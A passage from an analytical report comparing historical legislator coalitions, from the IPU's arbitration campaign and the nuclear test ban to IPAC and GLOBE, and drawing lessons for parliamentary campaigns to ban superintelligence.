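| Founders | Two legislators, Cremer and Passy | Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators | Six non-governmental organisations | Campaign groups and non-nuclear governments |
| Lawmakers involved | 94 at the first conference | 600 to 1,100 members | Sponsors of national laws, with no single list | Over 1,600 had pledged support by April 2024 |
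| Demand | Treaties sending disputes to arbitration | An end to all nuclear tests | A total ban on antipersonnel mines | A total ban on nuclear weapons |
| Method | Regular conferences and a plan for a court | Recruiting governments and using a treaty's amendment rule | National laws, then talks among willing governments | Pledges, motions and pressure to ratify |
| Result | A voluntary court in 1899 | A failed amendment in 1991; a treaty in 1996 that is not in force | A treaty in 1997, without the major military powers | A treaty in 2017, without any nuclear-armed state |
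| Lawmakers' part | Began the campaign | Began the conference; the US Congress halted American tests | Passed early national bans | Supported the treaty |

### A court for quarrelling states

William Randal Cremer, a carpenter and trade union leader, became a British MP in 1885. Two years later he presented the US president with a resolution asking for a treaty requiring the two countries to arbitrate any dispute that diplomats couldn't settle. According to BGIPU's *History*, a timeline by the IPU's British group, 234 MPs had signed it. That was about a third of the House of Commons, a much larger share than ControlAI has recruited. In the summer of 1888 Cremer met Frédéric Passy, a French economist and politician who wanted the same thing, and a year later they brought legislators from nine countries together in Paris.

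The gathering was mostly French and British. IPU's *Historical focus* counts 55 French members, 28 British and 11 others, five of them Italian. They nevertheless made the conference permanent and in 1892 opened a bureau in Berne. Their most important early resolution asked governments to sign treaties submitting all their differences to arbitration, though without "impairing their independence", according to another article in the series. A government could use that qualification to keep the disputes it cared about most out of arbitration.

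In 1895 the members adopted a plan for a permanent international court, drafted by the Belgian senator Édouard Descamps, and sent it to governments. The conference that created a court met at The Hague in 1899, but Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called it mainly to limit armaments, which were straining his budget. The delegates couldn't agree on armaments, but they set up the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Despite its name, this was a list of arbitrators from which two states could choose if both wanted to.

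The IPU describes itself as "instrumental" in setting up the court. That is plausible, because its members had spent years asking for one and Descamps was a Belgian delegate at The Hague. But the IPU's members had not brought the governments to The Hague, and the governments accepted the version of the court that bound them least. Any state could ignore the court and go to war, as the great powers did in 1914.

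Cremer's Anglo-American treaty fared worse. The two governments signed it in 1897, but the US Senate voted 43 to 26 in favor, three votes short of the two thirds required. Cremer's 234 British signatures did not help in the Senate, where he had no comparable list.

### Six governments and a network of legislators

Parliamentarians for Global Action grew out of small groups of world federalists (people who want stronger world institutions) in several parliaments. *Case for a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly* credits Nick Dunlop, a New Zealander in his twenties, with bringing them together. The network, then called Parliamentarians for World Order, had more than 600 legislators in 33 countries, an office in New York, and money from foundations, corporations and national parliaments, according to *At last, our voice is heard in the world* (Karamouzi, 2019).

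In 1983 the network began promoting a joint appeal by heads of government. On 22 May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania called on the five nuclear powers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The six leaders met in Delhi the following January and made a halt to testing one of their main demands. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a halt to Soviet tests that summer, and later announced in a letter to the six leaders that he was extending it.

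Dunlop thought the appeals had helped Gorbachev against hardliners in his own government, though he admitted he couldn't know what was happening in the Kremlin. His account in Spencer's *Interview with Nick Dunlop, April 1992* also gives a reason to doubt this, because Yevgeny Velikhov, who became Gorbachev's science adviser, had told Dunlop early in 1985 that he had already argued inside the Kremlin for a halt to nuclear tests. President Reagan refused to stop American tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own in 1987.

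The network's access to both Washington and Moscow is easier to believe. Some members of Congress hesitated to talk to Soviet officials because of the Logan Act, an old law against private citizens negotiating with foreign governments. Dunlop and his foreign colleagues could talk to them instead. By his account, they suggested to the Soviet deputy foreign minister that international inspectors check every space launch for weapons, and within two weeks Soviet diplomats had proposed it in Geneva. Al Gore had rejected the idea in Washington because he doubted that an American telephone company would let inspectors examine its satellites. Companies protecting their designs would raise the same objection to inspections of AI data centres.

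The network's success also caused resentment. Its contacts in Moscow helped the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, arrange for foreign seismologists to monitor the Soviet halt. Dunlop was pleased, but some of his legislators thought they should have made the deal and received the publicity themselves.

The six leaders had their own reasons for taking part. Karamouzi shows that Andreas Papandreou, the Greek prime minister, had campaigned against NATO but then kept Greece in it and renewed the agreement on American bases. Championing disarmament let him satisfy anti-American voters without weakening Greece's defences against Turkey. Middle powers may support limits on AI for similar reasons. A leader whose country has no frontier developers gives up little by calling for a ban, so the call doesn't show how much they would sacrifice to get one.

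### How a third of the parties forced a conference

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Article II allowed any party to propose an amendment. If at least a third of the parties then asked for a conference, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had to convene one. A majority of all the parties, including each of those three, had to approve the amendment for it to be adopted.

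The treaty had 116 parties in 1988, so 39 could force a conference and 59 could adopt an amendment. But Britain could block an amendment by voting against it, even if the other 115 parties voted in favor.

Parliamentarians for Global Action saw in 1984 that non-nuclear countries could use this rule to reopen the question of underground tests. Aaron Tovish, who developed the network's programme on the amendment, describes the effort in *Urging entry into force* (2006), an article published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The network took the idea to Alfonso García Robles, a Mexican ambassador and Nobel laureate, who gathered a group of sponsors. The UN General Assembly backed them three years in a row, but nobody submitted the amendment. The network then wrote at the same time to the president, foreign minister and leading disarmament official of each sponsoring country,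 pointing out that over 80 of the governments that had voted for the UN resolution were parties to the treaty.

On 5 August 1988, the 25th anniversary of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka and Yugoslavia submitted an amendment to ban all nuclear tests. Some accounts also list Venezuela. A coalition of campaign groups lobbied governments one by one to help collect requests for an amendment conference from a third of the treaty's parties, which took until March 1989. Togo joined because a New York nun had written to its president, according to *Partial Test Ban Treaty Amendment Conference Is ... On!* (Faille, 1989).

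The network had little success in Britain. Hansard's *Nuclear Test Ban* records that Margaret Thatcher declined to meet its delegation and referred it to a junior minister. Reid's *Action For A Comprehensive Test Ban* (1991) reports that only 37 MPs signed the motion supporting the amendment.

About 100 countries attended the conference in New York in January 1991. Britain and the United States had already said they would block the amendment, so nobody put it to a vote. Delegates instead voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to let their president, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, hold consultations and reconvene the conference later. Because this was a procedural decision, the two governments that opposed it couldn't veto it. The parties never amended the treaty.

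### Did the conference help to end testing?

Within two years of the conference, the Soviet Union, France and the United States had suspended their nuclear tests. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere, opened in Geneva in January 1994, and governments began signing it in September 1996. Parliamentarians for Global Action has claimed much of the credit, and its *25th Anniversary Commemorative Edition* describes the six-nation appeal as "widely credited" with making the treaty possible.

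Tovish makes the narrower claim that the effort to amend the old treaty "contributed decisively" to halting British and American tests. He argues that the conference showed how isolated the two governments were. It also gave American legislators publicity, since the network had announced the amendment on Capitol Hill, and while the conference was meeting, members of both houses proposed cutting off money for tests. Another worry was that governments would decide in 1995 whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries had renounced nuclear weapons, and many of those governments resented the continued testing.

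The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) is less positive, concluding that the amendment "never stood a chance" but added to the pressure for a ban. It also lists the Soviet Union among the amendment's opponents, which is probably a mistake, because Gorbachev sent the conference a message supporting a comprehensive ban.

Other events can explain much of what followed. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, links the Soviet suspension partly to protests in Kazakhstan over radioactive contamination. In France, the Green Party won almost 15% of the vote in regional elections a few weeks before President Mitterrand suspended tests. The French decision then helped Senator Mark Hatfield find 53 co-sponsors for a US suspension. Another leading sponsor, Senator James Exon, had reportedly been shocked by the devastation at the Nevada test site. The amendment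 conference got little press coverage because the Gulf War was about to start.

The amendment didn't create the interest in Congress either, because the House of Representatives had voted to suspend funding for tests in 1987, a year before anyone submitted it. President Clinton extended the American suspension in July 1993, and diplomats in Geneva had already been working on terms for negotiations for months when Alatas called a consultation in August at the network's suggestion. Tovish emphasizes this consultation because the United States announced that same morning that it would accept negotiations in Geneva. The amendment effort probably kept a total ban on the agenda when the American and British governments wanted it to disappear, but the evidence doesn't support calling the effort decisive.

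Legislators had a much clearer effect in Washington. Hatfield put his suspension into two spending bills. The two chambers removed it from the defence bill when they negotiated a final text, but it survived in a bill on energy and water. The Senate passed it by 55 votes to 40 and the House by 224 to 151. President George H. W. Bush opposed the suspension, but he couldn't veto it without vetoing the whole bill, which paid for projects in Texas and other states he needed to win in the coming election. He signed the bill in October 1992.

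The law stopped American nuclear tests for nine months and then allowed at most 15 before 30 September 1996. After that date, the United States could test only if another country did. Campaigners might seek a similar conditional commitment on AI. The law's sponsors also discouraged the permitted tests by allowing the government to test a warhead's safety or reliability only if it planned to install the resulting improvements, which would have been expensive. The government carried out none of the 15 tests.

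The vote in Congress also forced Britain to stop testing, because Britain used the Nevada site for its own tests. Britain had no say in the vote and already had a device in a shaft at the site. American legislators might have similar power over AI developers abroad that rent computing power in the United States.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named countries, and the United States and China are among those that haven't ratified. The US Senate voted it down in 1999. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, by the IPU's (2026) count, but ratifications by countries outside the 44 don't count toward the requirement.

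### Landmines and the way round a veto

Six organisations from the United States, Britain, France and Germany founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They included Human Rights Watch and groups that cleared mines or fitted victims with artificial limbs. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign. National groups agreed on one demand, a complete ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading antipersonnel mines. Each group raised its own money and decided how to lobby its own government. PauseAI's chapters have a similar freedom over tactics, but the landmine campaign managed without anything like PauseAI's brand licence.

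In 1992 Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans persuaded Congress to suspend American exports of antipersonnel mines for a year, and campaigners elsewhere could then ask why their own governments still sold them. In March 1995 Belgium's parliament passed the first national ban. These laws gave campaigners precedents to cite while governments were reviewing an existing treaty on conventional weapons. The governments decided by consensus, so any country could block a ban, and in May 1996 they agreed to only modest restrictions.

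That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban that no one had yet negotiated. Willing countries held their own talks, and at the final round in Oslo they could adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for its mines in Korea, and the others refused. In December, 122 countries signed, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

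*Unfinished Business* calls this a "bypass operation", in which negotiators create another forum because the established one has stalled. The test ban's supporters did something similar in 1996, when India blocked consensus on the finished treaty in Geneva. They took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could adopt it by majority vote. But they had already included a rule that let any one of 44 countries keep the treaty from taking effect. The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 countries and came into force in March 1999.

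Governments and campaign groups did most of this work. The early national laws probably helped, but Canada's foreign minister, Axworthy, took the decisive risk in Ottawa, and he did not need a vote of parliament to issue his invitation. A legislator who wanted an equivalent for AI would need a minister willing to embarrass the United States.

In 2025, however, legislators in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland voted to leave the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined it. Russia's absence had not stopped other countries from accepting the ban for a quarter of a century, but it gave Russia's neighbours a reason to abandon it. Countries that had banned superintelligence might likewise abandon their ban if a rival seemed close to building it.

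### The nuclear ban and its pledge

Parliamentarians for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament (PNND), a network dating from the early 2000s, tries to reach legislators both in countries that rely on nuclear weapons and in countries that don't. Its *Parliamentary Action Plan for a Nuclear Weapon Free World* (2017) covers reviews of nuclear policy by nuclear-armed states and NATO allies, as well as the proposed ban on nuclear weapons and regional nuclear-free zones. PNND also helped write a handbook for parliamentarians, van Riet and Ware's *Supporting nuclear non-proliferation and disarmament*, with contributors from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) including Anda Filip, who now runs the IPU. This work is closer to the training that standing parliamentary bodies now offer on AI than to a campaign with one demand.

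The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which began in 2007, has a single demand. Like the landmine campaign, it worked with governments willing to go ahead without the major powers. Non-nuclear governments negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations, while nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. In July 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the treaty, which bans possessing, using, testing and transferring nuclear weapons.

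Lawmakers' main contribution has come since then, through ICAN's parliamentary pledge, in which they promise to work to get their own country to sign and ratify the treaty. ICAN counted over 1,600 signatories by April 2024, and another 57 legislators signed in 2025, according to its annual report. The number still in office is probably lower, because signatories retire or lose elections.

Legislators have also attended meetings of the treaty's member states. In March 2025, a group called Parliamentarians for TPNW (2025) told these states that its legislators had introduced motions supporting the treaty and would use their control of budgets to argue for moving money away from nuclear weapons. The group also asked colleagues worldwide to sign the pledge. Guillaume Defossé, a Belgian MP, had presented a similar declaration at an earlier meeting, and several Canadians had joined him. Neither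 Belgium nor Canada has joined the treaty. Both belong to NATO, whose members rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and the pledge has not persuaded their governments to give up that protection.

Membership in the nuclear ban treaty has still grown. Kyrgyzstan signed and Ghana ratified in September 2025, which meant a majority of the world's states had signed or joined. In July 2026 the IPU counted 75 states parties and 25 more signatories. The treaty's first review conference was due to begin in New York on 30 November 2026, with South Africa presiding, according to Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025).

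The treaty has 75 parties, more than the one-third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm cascade could begin, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed it. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, to more than 9,700.

ICAN's director, Melissa Parke, argues that those states now have "no excuse" for defying the majority, as The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board* reports. Nuclear-armed governments and their allies reply that deterrence keeps them safe, and that a treaty without Russia or China would disarm only the countries that obeyed it. Supporters also expect the ban to work indirectly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable. ICAN says that at least 133 financial institutions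 expressed support for the treaty in 2025. Pressure from financial institutions could matter more for AI, because frontier companies, unlike nuclear arsenals, depend on private investors. But a bank gives up very little by supporting a treaty, and ICAN's figure doesn't show that any weapons maker lost money it needed.

### Strong texts and missing powers

The treaties in these four cases became stricter as the most important powers dropped out. In 1899, with the great powers present, governments agreed on a court that no country had to use. The nuclear powers accepted a complete test ban in 1996, but a condition for its entry into force has kept it from taking effect for thirty years. The two treaties written without the leading military powers are total bans, and both are in force, though not in the countries with the largest arsenals. Four cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest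 that campaigners who want a ban on superintelligence soon will be tempted to write it with willing countries, and that the result would probably leave out the United States and China.

The value of such a treaty depends on what countries outside it can still do to its members. The nuclear ban is a closer comparison for superintelligence than the landmine ban, because a nuclear war between countries outside the treaty could kill people in all 75 countries inside it. Those 75 countries may have made nuclear weapons harder to justify in public, but they are still exposed to such a war.

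Starting a process gave legislators less control over its outcome than they might have hoped. The IPU's founders promoted arbitration for ten years, and then a tsar set the agenda. Parliamentarians for Global Action forced a conference whose outcome two governments could veto. Still, the network had found an unusually valuable rule in Article II of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which let a minority of weak countries make strong ones attend. No AI treaty in force has such a rule, so campaigners can't repeat the manoeuvre, but they could ask for one in any future agreement. A treaty on AI will need frequent revision as the technology changes, and a clause that let a third of the parties call a review would stop the leading countries from postponing it indefinitely.

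Congress could stop nuclear tests by attaching a condition to the budget, because the government carried them out with public money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so Congress would have to prohibit their work to halt it, and a president who objected could veto the bill. A sponsor could attach the prohibition to a spending bill that the president wanted to sign, as Hatfield did with the testing limits, but AI companies and their investors would have far more to lose than the weapons laboratories did in 1992, and would presumably lobby harder.

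Other countries could also check that testing had stopped. In October 1993 a small British organisation, VERTIC, used public satellite images and seismic data on laptop computers to identify a Chinese nuclear test within hours. China first claimed it was an earthquake, then admitted the test the next day. By 2006 the treaty's monitoring network could detect explosions below 0.1 kilotons, less than a hundredth of the Hiroshima bomb's power, anywhere in Europe and Asia. An AI training run produces no seismic signal. Satellites can find a large data centre, but inspectors would need records or equipment inside it to learn what the chips were computing.

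The powers that stopped testing had also already carried out more than a thousand underground tests since 1963, and the Cold War was over. In 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the US energy secretary, heard the weapons laboratories' arguments and concluded that the existing arsenal would remain safe and reliable without further tests. By contrast, hardly anyone in the AI industry thinks it already has what it needs. Its leaders expect the most valuable systems to be ones they haven't built yet, which a ban would stop them from building.

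## What did coalitions of legislators achieve on technology companies, China and climate?

An AI company that legislators want to limit is usually headquartered in another country. British MPs had this problem with Facebook in 2018, so they asked other parliaments to join them in questioning the company, as the International Grand Committee on Disinformation. Two coalitions on other subjects have lasted longer. The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China (IPAC) has tried since 2020 to change how democracies deal with China, and GLOBE, founded in 1989, promotes environmental laws.

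### An empty chair in London

In 2018 Damian Collins chaired a House of Commons committee investigating disinformation. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered questions from the US Congress and the European Parliament that spring, but he refused to appear in Westminster. On 31 October, Collins and Bob Zimmer, who chaired a Canadian committee, invited him to a joint hearing. In their letter, they accepted that he couldn't visit every parliament and said nobody had held such a hearing before (UK Parliament, 2018).

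Facebook declined the request on 12 November, by which time five parliaments had joined it. The committees then offered Zuckerberg a video link, according to their second letter (UK Parliament, *'International grand committee' hearing*, 2018), but he didn't take it up. The London hearing on 27 November was due to include 24 legislators from nine parliaments (UK Parliament, *Parliamentarians from across the world to question Richard Allan of Facebook*, 2018). They questioned Allan, a Facebook vice president, while Zuckerberg's name tag sat at an empty chair (UPI, 2018). They also signed a declaration on governing the web (Mayhew, *Mark Zuckerberg empty chaired at first grand committee on 'fake news'*, 2018).

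The group grew from two parliaments to nine in four weeks. The hosts could move that fast because Collins's committee already had a room, staff and an inquiry under way, so nobody had to found an organisation or raise money. But adding parliaments gave them no more power to summon an American. That same month, the head of a small American software company that was suing Facebook visited London on business, and Collins's committee forced him to hand over internal Facebook documents. It could do this without foreign help because he was in Britain.

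The second meeting, in Ottawa in May 2019, gave foreign legislators a more formal role. Zimmer's committee made visitors from ten other countries ex officio members with the authority to question witnesses, according to the Canadian House of Commons' *International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy* (2019). A legislator from Saint Lucia could therefore question Google, which Saint Lucia's parliament could hardly have arranged alone. Twitter, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla also sent representatives. A committee investigating frontier AI could give foreign legislators the same role.

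Zuckerberg and his deputy Sheryl Sandberg stayed away again, although he had written two months earlier that he looked forward to discussing regulation "with lawmakers around the world". Zimmer told Facebook's representatives that the legislators in the room represented 400 million people. His committee then voted to serve both executives with a summons if they ever came to Canada.

The companies' representatives did accept that privacy law needed strengthening and that they should be more accountable for their algorithms. This conceded little, because Zuckerberg was already calling for regulation in general terms. The legislators were no more specific in their Ottawa Declaration. They promised to foster competition, make platforms more accountable, and protect privacy and democracy, but set no deadline and named no law that any of them would introduce.

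In Dublin that November, legislators from seven countries signed a set of principles. Their chair, Hildegarde Naughton, said that self-regulation by the companies was not sufficient, according to Oireachtas' *International Grand Committee meets in Dublin and agrees principles* (2019). The legislators also asked states for a temporary ban, until regulation was in place, on political advertising aimed at narrow groups of voters and containing false or misleading information (Oireachtas, 2019). This was the committee's most specific demand, but each country would still have had to decide who judged whether an advertisement was misleading.

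### Singapore at the table

Singapore had already made that decision. On 8 May 2019, less than three weeks before the Ottawa meeting, its parliament passed a law against online falsehoods that lets ministers order corrections. Edwin Tong, the minister who introduced the bill, attended the Ottawa meeting as a Singapore delegate. Techdirt's *Facebook Whistleblower Testifies Before 'Grand Committee On Disinformation'* (2021), a hostile article about the committee's fifth meeting, cites Human Rights Watch's finding that ministers issued several correction notices to opposition politicians and parties during the 2020 election campaign. Legislators from Ireland and Singapore could both sign the Dublin principles, although the same rule would have very different effects in their countries.

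The membership also helped Singapore's government at home. Both of its delegates to the fifth meeting, in Brussels in November 2021, held government posts. In their official account, they claimed "general endorsement" of Singapore's position that countries needed both regulation and broad partnerships to counter online harms. Techdirt concludes that Singapore's presence undermines the committee's credibility. But excluding Singapore would have removed one of the few countries that kept taking part. Legislators from 19 countries attended in London or Ottawa or signed in Dublin, but only those from Britain, Ireland and Singapore did all three.

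An AI coalition could face the same problem. Many governments would gladly sign a statement that AI must remain "under control", and some would cite it to justify controlling what their citizens can do with AI. A text is harder to misuse if it names the prohibited system and the body that decides whether a system qualifies.

### Laws that were already on the way

The committee's influence on national laws is hard to find, partly because its three most regular participants had all begun work on legislation before it first met. Singapore's parliament opened its inquiry into online falsehoods in January 2018. The British government announced in May 2018 that it would legislate on online safety. Ireland's government was already reviewing a proposed law when the legislators gathered in London (Meade 2018, *Facebook Fake News Inquiry*).

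The best evidence of influence concerns Collins, who in 2021 chaired the joint committee that examined Britain's draft Online Safety Bill. The committee heard evidence from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal research. According to Time, Collins noted that the draft would let a regulator demand evidence about how Facebook's algorithms worked, and his committee was considering whether the law should specify what the regulator could ask for. This power would deal with the problem he had met in London, because a regulator with legal powers over companies that serve British users doesn't need their chief executives to accept an invitation.

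The bill became law in 2023. Its maximum fines for companies are the same as those ControlAI later put in its draft ban on superintelligence. Collins probably applied what he learned at the hearings to the bill. But he had also run his own inquiry for over a year, and nobody has shown that any clause would have been different if British MPs alone had questioned Allan.

The committee depended heavily on its hosts. Canada, which had helped to found it, did not sign in Dublin because it had held an election 17 days earlier and its new Parliament hadn't met. In its report, Zimmer's committee had invited its successors to continue the work, but it couldn't oblige them to. By the end of 2020, none of the hosts of the first three meetings still chaired the parliamentary committee they had led at the time. Collins had lost his chairmanship and Naughton had become a minister. The international committee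 met three times in twelve months, then twice in the following two years, and the Brussels meeting may have been its last.

### A permanent alliance on China

IPAC's founders gave it a small permanent staff, which the Grand Committee lacked. Luke de Pulford, a British human rights campaigner, has run it since it began. Legislators from eight countries launched the alliance in June 2020, and legislators from Norway and Lithuania then joined. By February 2023 it had members from about 30 countries, according to DW's *Challenging China* (2023).

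In the founding statement that its members endorse, IPAC describes China's rise as a challenge that "will outlast individual governments and administrations". It therefore draws its co-chairs from different parties, so that it keeps a supporter in each parliament whichever party wins. The first American co-chairs were the Republican senator Marco Rubio and the Democrat Bob Menendez, and Japan's was a former defence minister, Gen Nakatani (The Week, *Lawmakers form global democratic coalition against China 'challenge'*, 2020). The alliance has continued although all three have since moved on. Menendez resigned from the Senate after a corruption conviction, Rubio became secretary of state, and Nakatani returned to the defence ministry.

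Coalition members who become ministers may still be useful to the coalition, but they then answer to a head of government. Rubio could sign any statement he chose on China when he was a senator, but as secretary of state he has to carry out the president's policy. A member's promotion therefore doesn't guarantee the government's support.

The alliance's staff do work that individual members can't easily do. IPAC (2024) points out that lawmakers struggle to commission research or develop policy with broad expert advice, while researchers struggle to reach politicians. In June 2024, IPAC started a forum where think tanks brief members and members develop campaigns. Most legislators who have signed an AI statement face the same difficulties. If a campaign supplies all their briefings, however, it also decides which experts they hear from.

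Outside donors pay for much of the alliance's work. The National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US Congress, says two of its institutes partnered with the alliance on a conference in Washington. The alliance's reported donors have also included the Open Society Foundations and a foundation backed by Taiwan's government. This funding makes it easy for Beijing to argue that its critics work for its rivals. It also makes the alliance vulnerable to politics in Washington, where the Trump administration withheld the endowment's funds in early 2025.

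### One text in five chambers

IPAC's campaign on Taiwan's status at the United Nations shows how a shared text can reach several parliaments. In 1971 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The resolution doesn't mention Taiwan, but Beijing argues that it settled Taiwan's status as part of China, and uses that reading to keep Taiwan out of international organisations.

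At a summit in Taipei in July 2024, IPAC's members agreed on a model resolution rejecting Beijing's reading and promised to seek votes on it in their own legislatures. The Australian Senate passed a motion on 21 August, proposed by one senator from each main party. The Dutch House of Representatives followed on 12 September, the European Parliament on 24 October, the Canadian House of Commons on 6 November and the British House of Commons on 28 November. Each chamber used its own wording and procedure. The Canadian motion needed the unanimous consent of the members present, while British MPs held a backbench debate.

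Five votes in four months is a better result than a list of signatures, because a motion records the position of a whole chamber. It is also much better evidence of coordination than similar bills introduced in the same year, because the members agreed on the text and announced their plan beforehand. The votes may also have prompted governments to make statements. In the British debate, the minister Catherine West told MPs that Resolution 2758 made no separate decision about Taiwan's status.

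The campaign succeeded partly because it asked for little. None of the motions bound a government, most of the governments concerned already thought that the resolution left Taiwan's status open, and nobody lost a job or an investment when a motion passed. A vote to ban the training of superintelligence would impose large costs on companies, and a government with a majority could block it. The closest equivalent for AI would be a motion that parliaments could pass without changing policy, such as one calling on ministers to support talks on an agreed definition of superintelligence. Five such votes would give negotiators a common text to start from, but would not show that any of the five chambers would accept a ban.

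### Reprisals against members

Countries that act together should also run less risk of Chinese retaliation, according to a newspaper cited in IPAC's account of its launch. In March 2021, after the EU, Britain, Canada and the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, China retaliated against individuals by banning several European and British politicians from entering the country. They included the IPAC co-chairs Iain Duncan Smith, Reinhard Bütikofer and Miriam Lexmann.

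The sanctions hurt China as well. In May 2021 the European Parliament refused to consider an investment agreement that Beijing wanted until China lifted its sanctions on MEPs. The Parliament had this leverage because the agreement needed its approval, and five politicians on a campaign's list would have had no comparable power.

Hackers also targeted the alliance. In March 2024 US prosecutors alleged that a group working for China's Ministry of State Security had sent more than 1,000 emails in 2021 to over 400 accounts belonging to people associated with IPAC. The emails contained tracking links that reported the recipient's location and device, which would help hackers plan a more serious attack. China denies such hacking. Many members learned of the hacking attempt only from the indictment, although American officials had informed some foreign governments about two years earlier.

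Any coalition that publishes its members' names gives opponents a list of targets. AI campaigners would be foolish to keep the names secret, because the names are their main evidence of support. But their secretariats will also hold private correspondence with legislators, draft bills and lists of wavering members. Someone needs to protect these and warn members when an attack happens, which a three-person office may not be able to do.

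Chinese state media call IPAC's members "anti-China" forces. Analysts in DW's report on its February 2023 symposium in Tokyo made the more useful criticism that its ability to formulate concrete measures is limited. The former prime ministers Liz Truss and Scott Morrison supported tougher policies there, but neither was in a position to adopt them. IPAC calls itself a "framing institution", meaning that it wants to change how politicians think about China. By that standard, a series of motions is a success. The record is weaker if the goal is to change trade, export or defence policy, where members' governments have other reasons for what they do.

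### GLOBE's chapters

GLOBE, the Global Legislators Organisation for a Balanced Environment, is more than thirty years older than most AI campaigns, and has had time to fail and recover. Its founding date is uncertain. GLOBE International gives September 1991 on one page and 1992 on another. But *Mis on GLOBE ja mis on tema taust*, written in about 2001 by Tarand, an Estonian member, states that GLOBE was founded in Washington in 1989 on the initiative of Hemmo Muntingh, a Dutch member of the European Parliament. Tarand also writes that Al Gore, the future US vice president, became GLOBE's president in November 1990, which makes 1989 much more likely. The later dates may reflect its registration in Brussels in 1992.

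GLOBE's members work through *national chapters*, groups of legislators within one parliament. The international staff gave chapters economic and policy advice to help them draft laws and check that governments carried out those laws, according to EDGE Funders. Chapters chose what to do with the advice. The landmine campaign similarly combined a common aim with national tactics, but GLOBE's aim was much broader, covering forests, oceans, energy and natural resource accounting.

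Tarand describes how this worked in Estonia. In September 1996, members meeting in Linz, Austria, decided to press parliaments across Europe at the same time to debate the link between energy and climate. The Estonian chapter held its conference in November, but had trouble getting other members of parliament to attend. Seminars and a press campaign followed, timed to coincide with parliament's work on an energy law. Tarand thinks they helped overcome parliament's indifference to a long-term energy plan. A dispute over privatising power stations then drew attention away from the subject for years.

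Tarand also credits GLOBE's aims with Estonia's Sustainable Development Act of 1995, which he says made Estonia the second country, after Costa Rica, to have such a law. His own account makes the connection doubtful. Two Estonians had attended a GLOBE conference in May 1992, but the parliament elected that autumn never contacted the organisation, and Tarand, who became environment minister, admits that he forgot to remind members to do so. That parliament passed the act in February 1995, near the end of its term. GLOBE may have influenced Tarand himself, but it had no chapter in Tallinn to push the law through.

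Tarand says GLOBE's work was partly responsible for the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s committee on trade and the environment, agreed in 1994. GLOBE had concentrated on the trade talks that led to the committee, hoping to restrict illegal timber, trade in endangered species and exports of polluting products. But Tarand says GLOBE still found its cooperation with the WTO disappointing.

### Summits, studies and insolvency

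From 2005 GLOBE grew quickly with British government support. Twice a year it brought together about 100 legislators from the G8 countries and five large developing countries. In Copenhagen in 2009 the American congressman Ed Markey and a Chinese legislator named Wang jointly presented principles for national climate laws, and the participants agreed to promote them at home. The US House of Representatives had already passed Markey's climate bill that June. The principles did not win the bill more support in the Senate, which never voted on it.

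GLOBE's summit meetings weren't always cross-party either. At the 2010 climate talks in Cancún, GLOBE had arranged to hand its proposals to Mexico's president, Felipe Calderón, but the appointment fell through because of "Mexico's internal politics", a South African MP told Deccan Herald. Only opposition members had come to GLOBE's meeting, and the speaker of the Mexican Senate criticised Calderón's climate policies there, so the president had little reason to support it.

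GLOBE International says in its publicity that its members have been "instrumental" in climate, biodiversity and conservation laws across the world, but independent research doesn't establish this. Fankhauser and colleagues' study of climate laws used GLOBE's data but didn't test whether GLOBE's chapters had any effect.

A researcher could compare countries that had active chapters with similar countries that didn't, but GLOBE presumably put its staff where legislators were already interested. Its collapse in 2014 offers a better test, because chapters everywhere lost support for a reason unrelated to their own progress. If GLOBE had been driving legislation, the passage of climate laws should have slowed more in countries that had supported chapters than elsewhere. But the Paris climate agreement a year later could hide this effect, since it pushed most governments to act.

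The collapse followed GLOBE's largest event, a meeting of lawmakers from 80 countries in Mexico City in June 2014 (Villanueva, 2014, *World Summit of Legislators urges national action on climate change*). The British company that ran the secretariat went into administration on 20 October, leaving unpaid creditors. The British ambassador to Mexico explained in the *Statement from HM Ambassador in Mexico Duncan Taylor* (2015) that his government wasn't liable for the debts. Outsiders would have found it hard to foresee the trouble. SourceWatch's *GLOBE International*, a wiki page, quotes the organisation as saying that it took money from governments, bodies such as the World Bank, and companies that joined its policy discussions, but notes that its website didn't name them.

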